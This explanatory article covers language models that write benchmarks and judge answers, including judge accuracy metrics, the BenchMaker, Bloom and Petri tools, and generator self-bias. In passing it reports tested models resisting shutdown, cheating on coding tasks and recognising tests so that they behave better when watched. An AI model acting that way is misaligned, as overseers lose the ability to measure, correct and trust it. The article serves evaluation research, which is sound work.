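# Strong language models as test writers and judges: how their verdicts go wrong and how filtering, correction and monitoring address it

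## What it means for one model to write and mark another's test

A benchmark is a set of questions, with a rule for marking the answers, used to measure what a language model can do. For years people wrote the questions and correct answers, and a simple program or a human reader marked the responses. Many teams now give part or all of that work to a strong language model. A model that writes questions, answers or labels for testing other models is called a generator. If its output is also used to train those models, it is called a teacher model. A model that scores, labels or compares other models' outputs is a judge model, and researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

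Suppose a company wants to know how well a small model handles chemistry. It asks a strong model to write 100 short-answer questions and an answer key. The small model takes the test. A judge model, which may be the same strong model, then reads each question, the answer in the key and the small model's response, and marks the response correct or incorrect. It marks 55 responses correct, and the company reports a score of 55%, possibly within a few minutes and without involving a chemist.

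### Where errors enter

Errors in the questions, the key or the verdicts can affect that 55%. A question may leave out a fact needed to solve it or rest on a false premise, so that no response deserves the mark. The key may give the wrong answer to a sound question, and a judge that follows it will reject the right response and accept one that repeats the key's mistake. Even when the question and key are both correct, the judge may return the wrong verdict, for instance by missing that two formulas are equivalent.

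Tests had faulty questions and answer keys before models began writing them. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, re-examined the 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark that human specialists wrote. One chemistry question gave molecular masses that made its conditions impossible to satisfy. Another item, in computer science, had a sound question but the wrong answer in its key. It concerned a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects the draft, and it asked for the acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The key gave "less than 1", but the correct answer is exactly 1.

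Only 668 items passed as released. Another 1,143 passed after repairs to the question, the answer key or the worked solution, and 689 remained in doubt. Faults in the test had caused much of the apparent ignorance of eight leading models. On the repaired benchmark, these models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer key had been wrong.

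Humanity's Last Exam is an extreme case, since few people can check its answers. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes an audit that removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%) from Arabic benchmarks, with the share ranging from 0.6% in one benchmark to 18.2% in another. The report also cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a long-standing multiple-choice exam, contain errors. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, points out that such errors last because hardly anyone revisits labels after release and the makers of later benchmarks copy them, mistakes included. Using a model to write questions adds more faulty items and removes the human author who might have noticed them.

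### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-based judging

The judge in the chemistry test looks at one response at a time, which is called pointwise judging. A pointwise judge can answer yes or no, as here, or give a score on a scale such as 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the model sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one. Some versions allow a tie, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that separates "both good" from "both bad".

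Pairwise judging requires many more verdicts as the number of models grows. Scoring ten models on 100 questions takes 1,000 pointwise verdicts. Comparing every pair of models takes 4,500, or 9,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to guard against position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. Pointwise scoring needs fewer verdicts, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that it may miss small differences between two answers and that its scores may drift when the judge model changes.

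Either format can include a reference answer for the judge to compare against. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, showing the answers in both orders, with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the judge. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before marking reduced this to 6, though it often copied mistakes from the answers it was marking. When GPT-4 solved the problem separately and its solution was added to the marking prompt, the failures fell to 3. But because GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, on a problem it could not solve, an error in the answer key would have replaced the error in judgement.

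### Why the practice spread

A program can check whether a response matches "42", but it cannot check an essay that way, and even a short chemistry answer can take a dozen correct forms. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a response shares with a reference text, so they do badly where a good answer can use different words. Expert readers follow the meaning, but they are slow, costly and not always consistent. Gu and colleagues present the judge model as a way to avoid this trade-off.

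The price difference is large. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists 21 judge models that cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. A token is a word or a piece of one. At 1,000 tokens per verdict, reading the 100 chemistry responses would cost between 1.5 and 50 cents. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts in five weeks.

New tests are also in steady demand because models outgrow the old ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models score close to the highest result recorded on it. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated, and saturation was more common among older ones. A generator can write a replacement in an afternoon, but the replacement may not last. Akhtar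 and colleagues found that expert curation made benchmarks more resistant to saturation, although the groups they compared also differed in age.

MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the usual starting point for the history of model judges. People wrote its 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and a model marked the answers. Each question has a follow-up turn. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4, which was also the judge. 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and the researchers compared these votes with GPT-4's verdicts.

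On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties; with ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random guessing. Agreement also rose from about 70% when the models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were far apart, so part of the well-known figure of "over 80%" comes from easy comparisons. The figure still persuaded many people that a model could stand in for a human marker. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers then adopted model judges before the evidence justified it, taking agreement with people as proof of quality without asking how good the human judgements were.

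### Measuring a judge

An agreement rate does not show which way a judge errs. Suppose a chemist marks the 100 responses without looking at the key and finds 50 correct and 50 incorrect. We treat the chemist's marks as ground truth, the labels the responses should have.

| | Truly correct | Truly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 45 | 10 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 40 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 45 out of 50, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Youden's J is the sum of the two minus one, here 0.70. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge no better than chance has a J of 0. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that accepts every answer, which has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0 and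 gives every model a score of 100%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that J is the fraction of the true gap between two models' scores that remains in their reported scores. With the error rates in the table, a model whose true score is x receives a reported score of 0.90x + 0.20(1 − x), or 0.20 + 0.70x. The small chemistry model's true score of 50% is reported as 55%, and a rival's 60% is reported as 62%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. This holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on both models. If it does, a small set of human labels is enough to estimate the distortion and correct it.

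The more accurate of two judges can be the wrong one to choose. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. One judge was right 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the more accurate judge missed 36 of the 83 violations, while the other missed 20. The more accurate judge also had the lower J value, 0.49 compared with 0.61. Violations were so rare that a judge could achieve high accuracy mostly by passing harmless responses.

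Real judges can also be too strict, the opposite of the error in the chemistry test. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts with human labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge accepted 897 correct answers and rejected 83, many of which were hedged or incomplete. It rejected 869 incorrect answers and accepted only 4. These counts give a sensitivity of 91.5%, a specificity of 99.5% and a J of 0.91, so the judge would understate a good model's score.

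Cohen's kappa answers a different question, namely how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the chemistry test the judge and the chemist agree on 85 responses, so p_o is 0.85. The chemist calls half the responses correct and the judge accepts 55%. By chance they would both say "correct" in 0.50 × 0.55 of cases and both say "incorrect" in 0.50 × 0.45, which adds up to 0.50. Kappa is therefore 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports similar figures from real data, with 86.7% agreement between judge and humans and a kappa of 0.71.

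Kappa changes with the mix of labels. If the same judge marks a stronger model, with 90 correct responses and 10 incorrect ones, agreement rises to 89% and kappa drops to 0.53, although J is still 0.70. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results for this reason. Norman and colleagues nevertheless want kappa to be the main figure reported for any judge, while Collot and colleagues hold that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the true labels are known. Collot and colleagues have the stronger argument when models are being compared against a trusted set of labels. Kappa is useful when there is no reason to trust one rater over the other, as with two human labellers.

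A published kappa can also depend on which comparisons it includes. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, far below the 0.70 in the chemistry test. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't fully explain the drop from 85% to 0.48, because with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa seems to include them.

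### Reliability, validity and the noise in human labels

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when asked again, and valid if it gives the right one. Chehbouni and colleagues take this distinction from social science measurement theory, which treats random error as a reliability problem and systematic error as a validity problem. Repeating the test exposes only random error. In Norman and colleagues' study, a small model, Qwen 3 8B, had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge, 0.992 out of 1, but also the worst position bias. When pairs were shown in both orders, it chose one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time.

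A judge can be consistent and still miss changes that should alter its verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording. Others changed how much the claim asserted, and human annotators confirmed that these called for a different verdict. With the judges set to be about equally steady, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. A test of consistency alone would have passed all seven. This is one narrow kind of judgement, and judges may do better on others.

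Checking validity requires correct verdicts to compare against, and the people who supply them also make mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers looked for errors in model outputs. Their chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.94 on whether a response refused the request, which is easy to see, and 0.64 on whether it was factually wrong, which takes effort to check. Compared with the researchers' careful labels, the workers missed factual errors, and they missed more when the response sounded confident.

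Noisy labels can also make a judge look better than it is. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how models respond when a user disagrees with them. On a four-way label, the kappa between judge and human was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two humans. But on the items where both humans chose the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. With the four labels merged into two, the figure was 85.2%.

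Some disagreements are not mistakes. Whether a remark is toxic can depend on who hears it, so two careful raters may give different but defensible answers. The usual procedure makes each rater pick one option and then combines the picks into a single "gold" label, which hides whether raters disagreed because someone slipped or because the remark was ambiguous. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity and found that this procedure selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for ambiguity.

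Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree, or that a protocol fixed in advance settles their disagreements, and they treat the result as the truth. This assumption is mild for the chemistry test, since a reference book or a second chemist can resolve most disputes. There is no such check for the Hawaii blog post, so "ground truth" there means whatever label the agreed procedure produces.

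## How a strong model generates a benchmark

The quickest way to get the chemistry test described above is to ask a strong model for 100 questions with answers. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of request with GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024, and compared the results with three human-made benchmarks. The generated questions stayed on topic, but their wording was similar, their answer keys contained more mistakes, and their actual difficulty barely changed when the prompt asked for easier or harder questions.

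Developers therefore split the work into stages, which depend on whether the test consists of questions with right answers or situations meant to bring out a behaviour, such as flattering the user.

### BenchMaker: a fixed question set

BenchMaker, Yuan and colleagues' pipeline, takes only a description of what the test should measure as input. For one maths test, this was just "Number Theory". The generator expands the description into a fuller account of the task, the questions and the answer options.

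The next step is a list of attributes, each with several possible values. For a chemistry test, these might be the topic (acids, gases, reaction rates) and the setting (a laboratory, a kitchen, a factory). For each new question, the program draws a combination at random, such as gases in a kitchen, and the generator has to write a question that fits it. Four attributes with five values each allow 625 combinations, which keeps the generator from repeating the same few questions.

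The generator writes the question, the reasoning, the options and the letter of the correct option in one response. It checks each part before moving on and starts over if it finds a fault. Yuan and colleagues first tried a single check of the finished item, which helped slightly in maths and hardly at all on questions modelled on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

The generator then sits its own exam. It answers the question several times, and the program takes the most common answer. If that answer differs from the key, the generator compares the two lines of reasoning and decides which answer to keep. The trial answers also provide an estimate of difficulty:

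β = (trial answers that differ from the key) / (all trial answers)

If the generator's answer differs from the key in 3 of 10 attempts, the question's β is 0.3. β predicted difficulty much better than asking the model how hard a question was. On the MMLU-Pro-style questions, β had a correlation of 0.42 with the actual error rate of 12 test models, compared with 0.09 for the generator's own rating of the finished question and 0.02 for the difficulty requested in the prompt.

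To make the test harder, the program shows the generator eight earlier questions with a high β and asks for a more difficult one. It also adds instructions such as "more than six reasoning steps". Because new questions tend to resemble the examples, the generator writes five candidates each time and the program keeps the one whose wording differs most from them.

Yuan and colleagues added these stages one at a time on a test modelled on MATH, a set of competition problems. Another model, Qwen-Plus, rated whether each problem was well posed and had a correct reference answer, on a scale where the human-made benchmark scores 1.

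| Version | Soundness of items | Error rate on hardest fifth | Correlation with MATH scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.665 | 0.635 | 0.687 |
| With attributes and choice among candidates | 0.623 | 0.628 | 0.778 |
| With both answer checks | 1.019 | 0.515 | 0.838 |
| With harder examples | 0.994 | 0.683 | 0.882 |
| Full BenchMaker | 0.930 | 0.768 | 0.935 |

When the answer checks improved the keys, the hardest questions became easier. Yuan and colleagues suspect that wrong keys had been marking good answers as failures, much as they did in Humanity's Last Exam. The later stages raise the difficulty again but lose some soundness. β may be part of the reason, since it is high for questions with wrong keys as well as for hard ones. A competent generator's answers will repeatedly differ from a wrong key, so the faulty question gets a high β and may then serve as an example for the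 next one.

The finished pipeline cost about half a cent and 25 seconds per question.

### Bloom: a behavioural test

Whether a model flatters its users depends on what it does over many conversations, so it can't be measured with an answer key. Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, generates these conversations. It divides the work into four stages, each carried out by a language model (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*).

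The researcher begins with a seed file that describes the behaviour, includes any example transcripts, and specifies the models, conversation length and other settings. In the understanding stage, a model reads this material and writes an account of the behaviour, how it arises and why it matters. Later stages reuse the account, which keeps their models on topic and makes them less likely to refuse the work.

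In the ideation stage, a model writes scenarios that each specify the situation, the simulated user, the standing instructions for the model under test (the target) and any tools the target can use. During the rollout, another model plays the user and makes up the tools' replies, adapting to the conversation. The rollout ends when the turns run out or the behaviour has appeared. In the judgment stage, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and can also score other qualities, such as realism. A further model writes a report on the full set of transcripts.

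*Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of whether assistants pick up traits from characters in stories, used Bloom to test whether a model would give harmful advice after a rude message. From a description of this behavior, Bloom produced 12 scenarios, including ones about an insulin dose, a tripping circuit breaker, tile adhesive for a bathroom floor and reviving a sourdough starter. GPT-4.1 played the user and judged the transcripts.

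Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10. Because of this cut-off, the rate can rank models differently from their average scores. A model that scores 6 in every conversation has a rate of 0 and an average of 6, while one that scores 7 in half of them and 1 in the rest has a rate of 0.5 and an average of 4.

Gupta and colleagues compared 16 models on four behaviours, using three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. On self-preservation, which includes resisting shutdown or replacement, Anthropic reported rates of 0.87 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.07 for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Claude models had the lowest rates overall, and a Claude model, Opus 4.1, wrote the scenarios, played the user and judged the results. Its judgments of itself were not always lenient, though, since its own rate on self-preservation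 was 0.85.

Bloom normally writes new scenarios on every run, so two researchers using the same seed file will test their target models on different scenarios. Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite the seed file with any result.

### Where the label comes from

BenchMaker uses the generator's own answer as the answer key. This takes the least work and is possible in almost any subject, but the checks show only that the model's answers are consistent. If the model repeats a misconception every time, more trial answers will not reveal it.

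Some questions have no best answer. In one item that Yuan and colleagues print, a man wins an award and forgets to thank his sister Lily, who organised the event that led to it. Asked how Lily will probably respond, the test-taker gets four options, and in all of them she congratulates him and adds that she feels overlooked. The key is C, for no apparent reason. Another item refers to a diagram that does not exist and asks for the probability that a balcony is larger than 8 square metres. The formula in the question gives every balcony an area of 14, so the key, 1.0, is correct, but the question is a poor test of probability.

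A source document can supply the label instead. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) builds questions from expert guidelines on teaching, diet and caregiving. (Bloom's taxonomy is a classification of learning goals, unrelated to Anthropic's Bloom tool.) The label then no longer depends on the generator's memory, and a reviewer can check it against the guideline. But the guideline may be wrong or out of date, and the generator can omit a condition that the answer depends on.

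In some fields a program can compute the answer. *ToolGate* (2026) has a generator write a question, a proposed answer and a script. The questions require FEniCSx, an open-source package for solving the equations of physics. Of 500 attempts, 478 had a script that reproduced the proposed answer. Only 128 distinct questions remained after further checks confirmed that models failed without the software and an agent succeeded with it. Running the script catches arithmetic slips and lets anyone repeat the calculation, but it doesn't show that the script solves the problem in the question. The generator wrote both the answer and the script, so one misreading could put the same mistake in each, and *ToolGate* keeps expert review before release.

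In Bloom, a transcript has no label until a judge reads it. For open-ended behaviour this may be the only practical choice, because nobody can write down in advance what the target will say. But it means there is no answer key to check beforehand, and the judge's errors directly affect the elicitation rate. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to decide whether a complex proof is right or whether code works. In *Fig* (2026), a newer tool for studying how models treat each other in games, a program checks some actions against the game's rules, and a judge with a written rubric assesses the rest.

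### Agreement with a human-made benchmark

To validate a generated benchmark, researchers can run the same models on it and on a human-made benchmark in the same subject, then check whether the scores correlate. Yuan and colleagues did this with 12 models and found correlations of 0.935 for MATH, 0.967 for MMLU-Pro and 0.958 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores fall on a straight line.

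These figures are less impressive than they look because the 12 models differed so much in ability. They ranged from small, early ones such as Phi-2 and Vicuna 7B to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-Plus, and almost any reasonable test would put such a mixed group in roughly the right order. The direct request, with none of BenchMaker's safeguards, already reached 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. Developers usually need to choose between models of similar ability, and on those comparisons MT-Bench's judge also agreed with people least often. Correlation also ignores the level of the scores, so it would still be perfect if the generated test scored every model 15 points too low.

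Yuan and colleagues argue that a few bad items need not upset a ranking. Suppose a share K of the items is faulty, and every model gets the same fraction p of those items marked correct. A model with accuracy a on the sound items then receives

reported score = (1 − K)a + Kp

Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the Kp terms and leaves the true gap multiplied by 1 − K. If 7.5% of the items are faulty, a true gap of 10 points becomes 9.25, and the models stay in the same order.

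The argument depends on p being equal for all models. A model that makes the same mistakes as the generator will match the generator's wrong answer keys and gain marks that better models lose. The generator itself is the most likely to do so, which inflates its score on its own benchmark. *Silencer* (2025) is an attempt to reduce this generator self-bias.

People often generate a benchmark because no human-made one exists for their subject, so they have nothing to correlate it with. They can only assume that a pipeline that worked for maths will also work for, say, insurance claims.

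### Human checks of a sample

Yuan and colleagues also checked 80 generated questions by hand, which requires no second benchmark. They found three with the wrong answer key and three with no correct option, an error rate of 7.5%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. That range includes the error rates quoted earlier for MMLU and the Arabic benchmarks, so BenchMaker's keys may be no worse than some written by people. Qwen-Plus flagged five of the 80 questions, but only three of those were among the six faulty ones the researchers found.

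Generators have improved since then. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write short questions and answers for the American school science standards. Automatic checks removed near-duplicates and questions at the wrong reading level, and a panel of three judge models vetted the rest, leaving 2,228 items. One of the researchers, who had taught school science for ten years and had not helped generate the items, reviewed 240 of them. She found no wrong answers, which suggests that at most about 1% of the benchmark's answers are wrong.

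The reviewer judged that 236 of the 240 questions fitted their standards. The other four were close to the subject but didn't test what the standard covers. For example, one standard concerns how the amplitude of a wave relates to its energy, but the question asked for the unit of frequency. She also noticed that none of the questions had a diagram or required pupils to interpret data, although the standards call for both.

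Although its answer keys were sound, the benchmark was too easy to be a good test of strong models. Seven of the nine models that took it scored above 90% at both school levels, and on most items at least 95% of the answers were correct. School science may simply be easy for current models, as Schroeder and colleagues suspect, and that probably also helps explain why the keys were sound. The top scorer, OpenAI's open-weight OSS 120b, may have had a small advantage because it was on the panel that decided which items to keep, and the panel dropped questions on which its members disagreed.

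Ratings are weaker evidence than a count of errors. Two experts rated the tasks and marking rubrics generated for *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a test of AI agents. The average ratings were 4.46 and 4.53, and 95.9% of the paired ratings differed by no more than one point. But when most ratings are 4 or 5, two people's ratings will nearly always be within a point of each other, even if they disagree about which tasks are poor.

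Reviewers of behavioural tests have to judge whether each situation is believable and whether it would reveal the behaviour being tested. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) took scenarios from Bloom's first two stages, among other sources, and had people review every machine-written scenario before it was used. A hundred paid participants then rated the scenarios for realism, with five people rating each one. They found the scenarios realistic on the whole but gave edge cases lower scores, which is a problem because a test of alignment needs edge cases.

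### Models with a known behaviour

Nobody knows how often a given model is sycophantic, so Bloom's measured rate can't be compared with a true one. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested Bloom on models whose behaviour they knew. They instructed a Claude model to display each of ten quirks, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects or becoming steadily more peppy. Bloom then tested the instructed model and the ordinary version in 50 conversations each, without showing the instruction to the models that played the user and judged the transcripts.

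Bloom separated the ordinary model from the instructed one for nine of the ten quirks. For the defence of objects, Anthropic reported a rate near zero in the ordinary model and about 70% in the instructed one. Bloom showed no difference for self-promotion. That result may be correct, because Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

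This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong, deliberate behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtle or unplanned ones. Gupta and colleagues instructed the quirky models with the same behaviour descriptions that they put in Bloom's seed file, so Bloom tested for exactly what the models had been told to do. A tendency that arises by accident in training won't match a description so closely. Distinguishing a rate of 0% from one of 70% also doesn't show that a reported rate of 30% is accurate.

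Gupta and colleagues checked the judge separately by scoring 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and having 11 models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, so it put the transcripts in nearly the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, GPT-5 0.47 and OSS 120b 0.23. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scores best at the top and bottom of the scale, which helps when a threshold decides the result.

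Gupta and colleagues refined the judging prompt by studying the mistakes of the two Claude models, and they acknowledge that this probably contributed to those models' lead. With only forty transcripts, the figure for Opus 4.1 could be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.92 by the usual approximation, and the range for Sonnet 4.5 overlaps with it. Anyone who uses a different judge, or looks for a different behaviour, needs a new set of hand-scored transcripts.

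Judges also differed in consistency. When each judge scored the same 50 transcripts five times, the Claude models' scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied considerably, especially on self-preservation and on whether a model's stated reasoning matched its actions. A single GPT-5 score is therefore noisy, and an average of several is more reliable.

### How the choice of models changes the result

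The other stages also affect the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues asked four models to write 100 questions each for a test of political bias. Almost all of GPT-5's questions were neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Giving the writer two charged examples made its questions more charged in both directions, and letting it search the web made them mostly neutral. The same target could look more or less biased depending on which set of questions it answered.

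The model that plays the user also affects the scores. With the same scenarios and judge, most models drew out the quirky version's growing peppiness so clearly that it scored about 6 points above the ordinary version on the 10-point scale. When GPT-5 played the user, the difference was about 1 point.

Rankings are steadier than rates, but they also change with the settings. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by their tendency to favour themselves when asked to choose between options, then varied the settings. They measured the stability of the ranking with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the order never changes and 0 when there is no agreement. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation and 0.38 when they varied how much Bloom's own models reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration,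 as it had been in Anthropic's earlier, separate evaluation, but the order of the other three was much less certain.

An outside test found a smaller effect. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) extends Bloom by tilting the target's choice of words towards the behaviour under study. It tested a small Qwen model for encouragement of self-harm, and changed which model wrote the scenarios and judged the transcripts. The behaviour appeared in 99.5% of cases with Google's Gemma 4 in both roles, and in 89.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both. Either result would lead to the same conclusion, but the method had pushed the behaviour almost to its maximum, which left little room for disagreement. A 10-point difference would matter more near the middle of the scale.

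Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a companion tool to Bloom that explores a model's behaviour more broadly, warns that its scores are mainly useful for comparing models, and the same applies to Bloom. The absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could provoke the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

### Bloom's successor and the problem of realism

In May 2026 Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that Petri would be independent of any AI company. Bloom is now part of the same system. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a tester describes the behaviour in a text file and assigns separate models to write the scenarios, play the user and judge the transcripts. The tester can also request variations on a scenario, such as added emotional pressure, to see whether the behaviour persists. Five scenarios with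 two variations each make 15 tests, counting the originals. The judge now scores every transcript for realism and for signs that the target model detected the test.

Those two scores address a weakness that Gupta and colleagues had already seen in newer Claude models, which often wrote that they seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily a model can tell a test from real use. They showed a judge one Petri transcript and one from real use, and asked which was real. The judge picked the generated coding transcript as the real one only 4.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The figure rose to 32.8% when the model running the test could draw on real system prompts, tools and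 code.

Using real materials alone did not help when the scenario was implausible. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, real materials left the figure near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%.

Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often their main target, Sonnet 4.5, cheated on the coding tasks when the tests looked more real. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which covers more behaviours and several pairings of tester and target, reports that realistic materials can sometimes affect the behaviour a test elicits. In its tests of compliance with harmful requests, the results for GPT-5.6 as the tester cover only the condition with a real codebase, because the model's refusals left no usable results for the other two.

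## How a model's tests and verdicts come to favour its own answers

Suppose a strong model writes 100 questions with an answer key, and the key is wrong on 10 of them. If the model takes its own test and repeats those 10 mistakes, it scores 100, although only 90 of its answers are right. A second model that also gets 90 right, but makes its mistakes on 10 other questions, scores 80. It loses 10 marks for its own mistakes and another 10 for being right where the key is wrong. Even a model that answered every question correctly would score only 90, which is lower than the score of the model that wrote the test.

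The gap shrinks if the two models share some mistakes. If the rival repeats s of the generator's 10 wrong answers, its score is 100 − 2(10 − s), or 88 when s is 4. Yuan and colleagues argue that faulty items do not change the ranking, but that does not hold here because the generator gains more from those items than its rival does.

### How large the generator's advantage is

A high score on a self-made test proves little, since the test may simply be easy. In *Silencer*, largely the same team that built BenchMaker dealt with this by comparing each model with a group of reference models:

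relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models on the same test

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-made test

If a model scores 72% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, its relative score is 1.20. If it scores 55% on a human-made test where the reference models average 50%, its relative score there is 1.10. Its self-bias is the difference between the two relative scores, 0.10.

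Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests with BenchMaker, and the team used MATH and MMLU-Pro as the human-made benchmarks. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the reference models average 60%, these biases amount to about 6 and 3.5 points, enough to reorder models of similar ability.

A statistical check of the human-made benchmarks used as baselines suggested that two of the seven models had seen MATH questions in training and four had seen MMLU-Pro questions. Their inflated scores on those benchmarks make their self-bias look smaller than it is, and make the other models' self-bias look larger. Averages across the seven models are more reliable because the same seven formed the reference group, so their relative scores on the human-made test average exactly 1 whether or not some of them had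 seen it.

To find where the advantage comes from, the team changed one part of the test at a time.

| Source of bias | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human questions, model's own answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | Model's questions, reworded and answered by others | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | Human questions reworded by the model, human key | 0.021 | 0.006 |

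Wrong labels account for 67% of the sum of the three parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. That sum is larger than the measured self-bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so the parts must overlap, and the percentages are only a rough guide. In the second row, "others" refers to OpenAI's o3-mini, which stood in for human annotators. Two of the seven generators also came from OpenAI, so o3-mini may have shared some of their mistakes. The wrong-label figure doesn't depend on o3-mini, because people wrote both the questions and the key that the model's answers replaced.

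The team also proved that self-written keys raise scores on average. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. If the model writes the key and later answers the question afresh, the two match with probability Σ p_i(y)². Average this over T models, then subtract the average match over all pairings of key-writer and test-taker. The difference is

(1 / 2T²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y [p_i(y) − p_j(y)]²

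Two models that answer with different probabilities match their own answer keys more often, on average, than each other's, because the gap is half the sum of the squared differences between those probabilities. Suppose a question has two options, and one model picks A 80% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. They match their own keys 68% and 52% of the time, but each other's only 44%, whichever option is correct.

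### Mixing generators to dilute the bias

*Silencer* also proposes a remedy, which needs several generators and has four steps:

1. **Pooled attributes.** Every generator receives the attribute lists of all the generators and merges them, so that none writes only about its favourite subjects.
2. **Cross-paraphrase.** A generator chosen at random rewords each question without changing its meaning.
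3. **Label calibration.** All the generators answer the question. The one that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on the key again.
4. **Weighted ensemble.** A program combines the generators' tests, at first with equal weights. It correlates the models' scores on each test with their scores on the combination, gives more weight to tests that correlate well, and repeats this until the weights settle. It then draws questions from each test in proportion to its weight.

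Across three subjects and two methods of generating questions, the average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. On MATH, BenchMaker's starting correlation was 0.79, lower than in its first evaluation, which used more questions per topic and a more uneven group of models.

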